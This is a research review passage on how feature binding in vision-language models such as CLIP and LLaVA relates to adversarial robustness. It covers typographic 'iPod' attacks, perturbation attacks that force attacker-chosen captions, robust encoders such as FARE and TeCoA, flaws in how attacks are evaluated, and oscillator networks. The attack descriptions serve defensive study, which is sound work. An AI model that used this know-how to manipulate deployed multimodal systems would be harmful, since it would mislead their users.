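Written words can mislead a model without any hidden pixel changes. In 2021, OpenAI researchers put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This is a *typographic attack*, in which the model identifies an object as the thing named by the text on it.

When CLIP mistakes an apple with the word "iPod" on it for an iPod, the error resembles misbinding, because the word is in the image and seems to end up attached to the wrong thing. But CLIP can make this error without attaching the word to anything. If its image vector contains both "apple" and "iPod", and the signal from the word is stronger, CLIP will answer "iPod" even if the vector doesn't record which object carries the word. A test of binding would need two objects, with a written label on one of them, and a question about each.

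*Dyslexify* (2025) traces the effect to attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder, which pass information about written words to the summary token. Suppressing these heads made CLIP more resistant to misleading words, with little change in its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The same method might not work in LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't use the summary token.

### Rewriting a colour and swapping two

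The selective attacks show that an altered image can change what a model reports about one object while many other answers stay the same. This is different from making two objects exchange features. The vectors from the first example in this reference make the difference exact:

| Description | Sum of features (red, blue, square, circle) |
|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle (the true scene) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
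| Blue square and blue circle (one colour rewritten) | (0, 2, 1, 1) |
| Blue square and red circle (colours swapped) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

Swapping features between two objects tests binding more directly than changing one object's colour, because a swap changes only how the features are paired, whereas a new colour changes which features the model detects. None of the image attacks described here used a swap. Ahn and colleagues included swaps in their attack on CLIP, but they changed the captions rather than the images.

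A swap may be possible. Assouel and colleagues made VLMs report another object's colour by exchanging position information inside the model, and an altered image might disturb the same information. But a swap could be difficult, because at least two answers have to change together. Nie and colleagues cite an earlier attack that changed three concepts in the same image less than 10% of the time.

A successful swap would still need a control, since an attacker could get the same answers by changing each colour separately. One could compare the smallest pixel changes that make the model label a red square and a blue circle as a blue square and a red circle with the smallest that make it label them as green and yellow. If weak binding helps the attacker, the swap should need smaller changes, after allowing for how easily the model confuses each pair of colours. If both need changes of the same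 size, the attack probably works by altering the colours themselves. Overlapping feature directions, as in the superposition account, could make that possible even in an image with only one object.

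## Robust encoders and object-grouping networks under attack

If weak binding makes VLMs easier to attack, changing either a model's binding or its robustness should also change the other. Researchers have trained image encoders to resist attacks, and these encoders may bind features better or worse than before. Others have built networks that group features into objects, and these may be harder to fool. Most of this work had other aims, so it provides only indirect evidence about the link between binding and robustness.

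### Training an encoder on adversarial images

*Adversarial fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing encoder on images altered to fool it. The usual baseline for CLIP is FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust CLIP*. Each training step starts with a photograph *x* and the vector φ₀(*x*) that the original CLIP produces for it. Projected gradient descent then searches within the perturbation budget ε for an altered photograph *z* whose vector in the new encoder, φ(*z*), is as far as possible from φ₀(*x*). Finally, training adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance:

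$$\text{loss}(x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|^2.$$

Training FARE takes two passes through the ImageNet photographs, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Its vectors for unaltered photographs stay fairly close to CLIP's, so FARE can replace CLIP's encoder in LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the rest of the model. Attacks with a budget of 4/255 made LLaVA write a sentence of the attacker's choice in all 150 attempts with ordinary CLIP, and in none with FARE trained at the same budget.

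The loss compares only the single vector that CLIP matches with captions, so it doesn't directly protect the patch tokens that LLaVA-1.5 uses. It also adds up the squared errors over the whole vector, so losing a small component adds little to the loss. In the analysis by Uselis and colleagues, the pairing of colours and shapes was in such a component. Fine-tuning could therefore damage the pairing while leaving most of the vector intact.

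An older method, TeCoA, does even less to make the encoder keep pairings. It trains the encoder only to match an altered ImageNet photograph to the name of its main object. An encoder could do this without recording the object's colour or anything about a second object.

### Hallucination scores of robust encoders

Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA on POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects are in an image. A model that always answered "yes" would get an *F*₁ score of 67%. LLaVA scored 84.5% with ordinary CLIP, 76.3% with FARE and 72.2% with TeCoA. Versions trained against perturbations half as large scored higher, at 80.8% for FARE and 75.9% for TeCoA, so stronger protection came with more errors on ordinary photographs.

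More extensive training can avoid most of this loss. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) trained LLaVA in the normal way around a robust encoder the same size as CLIP's. This encoder had learned from adversarial images throughout its training on captioned web images, instead of only in a short final stage. In another version, they also trained the projector and language model on adversarial images but kept the encoder unchanged. The last column of the table shows accuracy under a strong attack with a budget of 8/255.

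| Encoder in LLaVA | POPE (*F*₁) | Visual questions | Questions about written text | Visual questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 86.4% | 54.6% | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 77.1% | 48.5% | 31.0% | 14.2% |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 83.4% | 51.9% | 39.0% | 25.9% |
| Same encoder, rest of LLaVA also trained on attacks | 84.8% | 49.4% | 36.3% | 30.2% |

Malik and colleagues conclude that training for robustness improves a model's grounding in the image. This is true compared with FARE, but ordinary CLIP still had the highest POPE score. FARE is meant to be plugged into an existing VLM, so its disadvantage may come partly from the lack of joint training. The large-scale encoder also had far more training data.

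The last two rows show that POPE is a poor measure of visual detail. Training the rest of LLaVA on adversarial images raised the POPE score by 1.4 points but lowered accuracy on questions about written text by 2.7 points. Since both versions used the same encoder, the higher POPE score cannot come from better binding in the encoder. It may reflect a change in how readily the language model answers "yes".

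### What happens to colours and locations

Reading small text requires fine detail, which robust encoders may lose. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first layer of FARE, which turns patches into vectors, suppresses rapid changes in brightness or colour more than CLIP's does. Like a slight blur, this weakens the fine noise that attackers add, but it could also weaken the corners that distinguish a small square from a circle.

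The next step, the first attention block, responds in almost the same way to every image. Nie and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between its outputs for unrelated photographs, and between its outputs for photographs and a plain white image:

| Encoder | Two photographs | Photograph and white image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| TeCoA | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| FARE | 0.985 | 0.95 |

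A simple model makes these figures easier to interpret. Suppose that each output is the sum of a part shared by all images, with length *s*, and a part specific to the image, with length *d*. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to the shared part, the similarity between two outputs is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+d^2}.$$

A similarity of 0.37 means that the specific part is about 1.3 times as long as the shared part. At 0.985, it is only 0.12 times as long. FARE's first attention block therefore still passes on some information about the image, but only as a small part of its output.

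The encoder still retains information about the image at that point, because the network adds the attention output to each patch's existing vector. A red patch can still be distinguished from a blue one even if attention adds the same thing to both. But patches exchange little information in this block. The encoder needs this exchange to recognise shapes, though it can still happen in later blocks. Nie and colleagues found that the first block of ordinary CLIP most resembled the third to sixth blocks of the robust encoders, which suggests that the robust encoders delay the early processing rather than skip it.

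They also replaced the first attention output of ordinary CLIP, wholly or largely, with a fixed pattern. Accuracy hardly changed on common objects (from 88.1% to 88.3%) or types of scene (from 66.8% to 67.2%). It fell from 90.8% to 84.1% on kinds of food and from 54.8% to 42.2% on satellite images, which may depend more on texture. CLIP can evidently name the main content of a photograph without most of this block's output, but that task doesn't require the model to keep two objects' features separate.

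Locations may be less affected than small shapes. CLIP adds a position vector to each patch before the first attention block, and a fixed attention output would not remove it. But a robust encoder has fewer blocks left to combine a patch's position with the colour and shape of the object there. If blurring mixes colours across the boundary between two nearby objects, it could also cause errors that look like swaps.

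A few captions published by Schlarmann and colleagues suggest what robust encoders lose on unaltered photographs. LLaVA described a train as yellow and blue with ordinary CLIP, but mentioned only yellow with the robust encoders FARE and TeCoA. In another photograph, it reported two horses with ordinary CLIP and one with either robust encoder. The captions from the robust encoders omit details, but none moves a feature from one object to another. There are only a few examples, and they were chosen to illustrate the method.

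Swapped captions or questions about the colours of similar objects, like those in *InstaBind-Lite*, would test the effect on binding more directly. A robust encoder that sees less detail will probably make more errors of every kind, so the comparison should also include crops of single objects. If robust training harms binding in particular, errors that match a neighbour's colour should increase more in the full photograph than in the crop. Researchers could also repeat Huang and colleagues' probes on the patch tokens of a robust encoder, to separate information about pairing from information about features.

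### Attacks that are too weak

A model can also appear robust because the attack was poorly suited to it. White-box attacks follow gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. If a defence adds random noise or repeats a calculation many times, the gradients may fail to lead the attack to a damaging change even though one exists. A fair test therefore has to attack the complete defended model. If that model behaves randomly, the attacker can average the gradients over many runs, a method called *expectation over transformation*.

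The strength of the attack matters even without randomness. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA with FARE at a budget of 8/255. Its average caption score was 39.0 under a single attack and 13.0 under an ensemble of attacks, which tried several correct captions and repeated the failed attempts at higher numerical precision.

Two studies of FARE and TeCoA differ even more. Both used encoders trained at 4/255 and attacked them with the same budget. The table shows the encoders' average accuracy at naming what is in an image, over 13 datasets in the first study and 16 in the second.

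| Encoder | Schlarmann and colleagues, unaltered | Schlarmann and colleagues, attacked | Nie and colleagues, unaltered | Nie and colleagues, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 54.2% | 31.9% | 49.6% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 61.1% | 32.4% | 56.2% | 52.8% |

The choice of datasets can hardly explain why FARE lost 28.7 percentage points under attack in one study and 3.4 in the other. One possible explanation, which Nie and colleagues do not discuss, is that their altered images were made to fool ordinary CLIP. Such images do little harm to robust encoders. When Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to fool LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, its caption score fell to 3.1, but LLaVA with FARE scored 105.3 on the same images.

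Nie and colleagues replaced the layers of ordinary CLIP with FARE's one after another, starting from the input. Replacing the first layer raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0% on one dataset, and replacing the first attention module as well raised it to 80.7%. They conclude that robustness arises mainly in the first layers. But if the attack was tuned to ordinary CLIP, replacing an early layer could make that attack fail without making the model resistant to a new one. The similarities between attention outputs don't have this problem because they were measured on unaltered images.

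Nie and colleagues used their findings to build a defence that blurs the image slightly and mixes a fixed pattern into the first attention output, leaving the original weights unchanged. They tested it in two complete VLMs against V-Attack, the method that replaces one object's identity through its value vectors, at a budget of 16/255. LLaVA's captions named the original object in 21.3% of cases without the defence and in 85.3% with its strongest version. For Qwen3-VL, the share rose from 28.7% to as much as 76.7%.

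These gains are hard to attribute to better binding, because the defence mostly removes detail and does not teach the model which features belong together. The test also measured only whether the model still named the attacked object, so it could not detect swapped features.

Random noise has a similar effect. When Malik and colleagues added noise to the images given to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, its performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of robust models. The noise raised the similarity between the encoder's vectors for altered and original images from 0.53 to 0.71. Much of the benefit remained when the attacker averaged over noisy copies, but Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the defence does not hold against an attacker who can adapt fully to it. Still, the experiment shows that disrupting an attack can restore many correct answers without changing how a model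 binds features.

### Grouping features by synchrony

Studying networks designed for grouping is a more direct way to look for a benefit from binding. An early attempt used *segmentation* networks, which label every pixel of an image. In 2020 and 2021, Islam, Kowal and colleagues blended pairs of photographs and trained such networks to separate and label both. They described this as feature binding and reported greater resistance to attacks. However, blending photographs also makes the training data more varied, which could make a network's responses smoother without changing its binding.

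Oscillator networks build grouping into the units themselves. The idea comes from a theory in neuroscience that neurons representing the same object are active in synchrony. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, based their network on the Kuramoto model, a set of equations from physics for oscillators that influence each other. In its original form, each oscillator has a phase θ, an angle that changes at the rate

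$$\dot{\theta}_i = \omega_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i).$$

Here ω is the oscillator's own speed, and *J* is the strength of the connection between two oscillators. A positive *J* pulls their phases together, and a negative *J* pushes them apart. Suppose two oscillators start at phases of 0° and 60°, with ω = 0 for both and *J* = 1. After one step of size 0.5, their phases are about 25° and 35°, so the gap has shrunk to about 10°.

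Phases can store the pairing that a list of features loses. Suppose the units for red, blue, square and circle each have an arrow of length 1, whose direction represents the unit's phase. For a red square and a blue circle, the red and square arrows point up, and the blue and circle arrows point down. For a blue square and a red circle, the red and circle arrows point up, and the blue and square arrows point down. Both scenes contain all four features, but the sum of the red and square arrows has length 2 in the first scene and 0 in the second. Miyato and colleagues' network computes its output from its units in much the same way, using the lengths of weighted sums.

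Their units are arrows in two or more dimensions. At each step, the network computes how the image and the other units influence each arrow. It keeps only the part of this influence at right angles to the arrow (the *projection*), adds a multiple of that part and the arrow's own rotation to the arrow, and rescales the result to length one. Training sets the connections.

The oscillator network is good at finding objects without labels. On rendered scenes of up to ten textured objects, its best version had a grouping score of 88.5, where 0 is random and 100 is perfect. The best slot-based method in the comparison scored 92.9. The oscillator network also grouped patches in photographs better than DINO and MAE did. These scores, like the same-object probes, don't measure whether the network assigns colours to the right shapes.

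### Whether grouping makes the oscillators robust

Miyato and colleagues tested robustness on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. None of the networks had been trained on adversarial images. For the oscillator networks, the attack averaged over random runs.

| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
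|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Vision transformer | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Oscillators, convolution | 88.9% | 58.9% |
| Oscillators, convolution and attention | 91.2% | 51.6% |

These differences are large, but two of the paper's comparisons suggest that grouping does not cause them. The first removes the projection, so that the full influence acts on each arrow before rescaling. In a version of the network with two-dimensional arrows, this lowered accuracy under attack from 64.9% to 0.1% and raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 84.6% to 89.9%. In the network for rendered scenes, it lowered the grouping score only from 80.5 to 79.0, which is within the variation between training runs. A network can therefore group objects well without the component that robustness seems to depend on.

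The number of dimensions also affects grouping and robustness differently. The grouping score fell from 80.5 with four-dimensional arrows to 44.6 with two-dimensional ones, yet Miyato and colleagues report that two dimensions help robustness. They attribute this to a strong regularising effect and say it needs further analysis.

Miyato and colleagues measured grouping and robustness in separate networks trained on different images, which limits these comparisons. Most CIFAR-10 photographs show one main object, so classifying them rarely requires keeping several objects apart. However, the experiments do not rule out the possibility that synchrony helps the classifier group the parts of that object.

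Extra computation is an unlikely explanation, since the network without the projection updates its units just as many times. Smoother responses may explain part of the effect. Miyato and colleagues trained ordinary ResNets on noisy images until their accuracy on unaltered photographs roughly matched the oscillator network's. Under attack, these ResNets were right 22% to 26% of the time, well above zero but far below the oscillator network's 64.9%.

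The rest of the difference could come from real robustness or from gradients that are hard for an attack to follow. With two-dimensional arrows, the units fluctuate from one step to the next, so a gradient calculated through several steps may poorly predict the effect of changing a pixel. Averaging over random runs deals with the randomness but may not solve this problem. Useful checks would include an attack that needs no gradients and one designed around the oscillator updates.

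Robust encoders have been used in complete VLMs since FARE, but Miyato and colleagues tested their oscillator network only on images and Sudoku puzzles, without a language model. Before building an oscillator VLM, researchers could train one oscillator network on scenes with several objects and measure feature pairing, grouping and robustness together. Removing the projection from that network would show whether it can lose its robustness and still assign the right colour to each shape.
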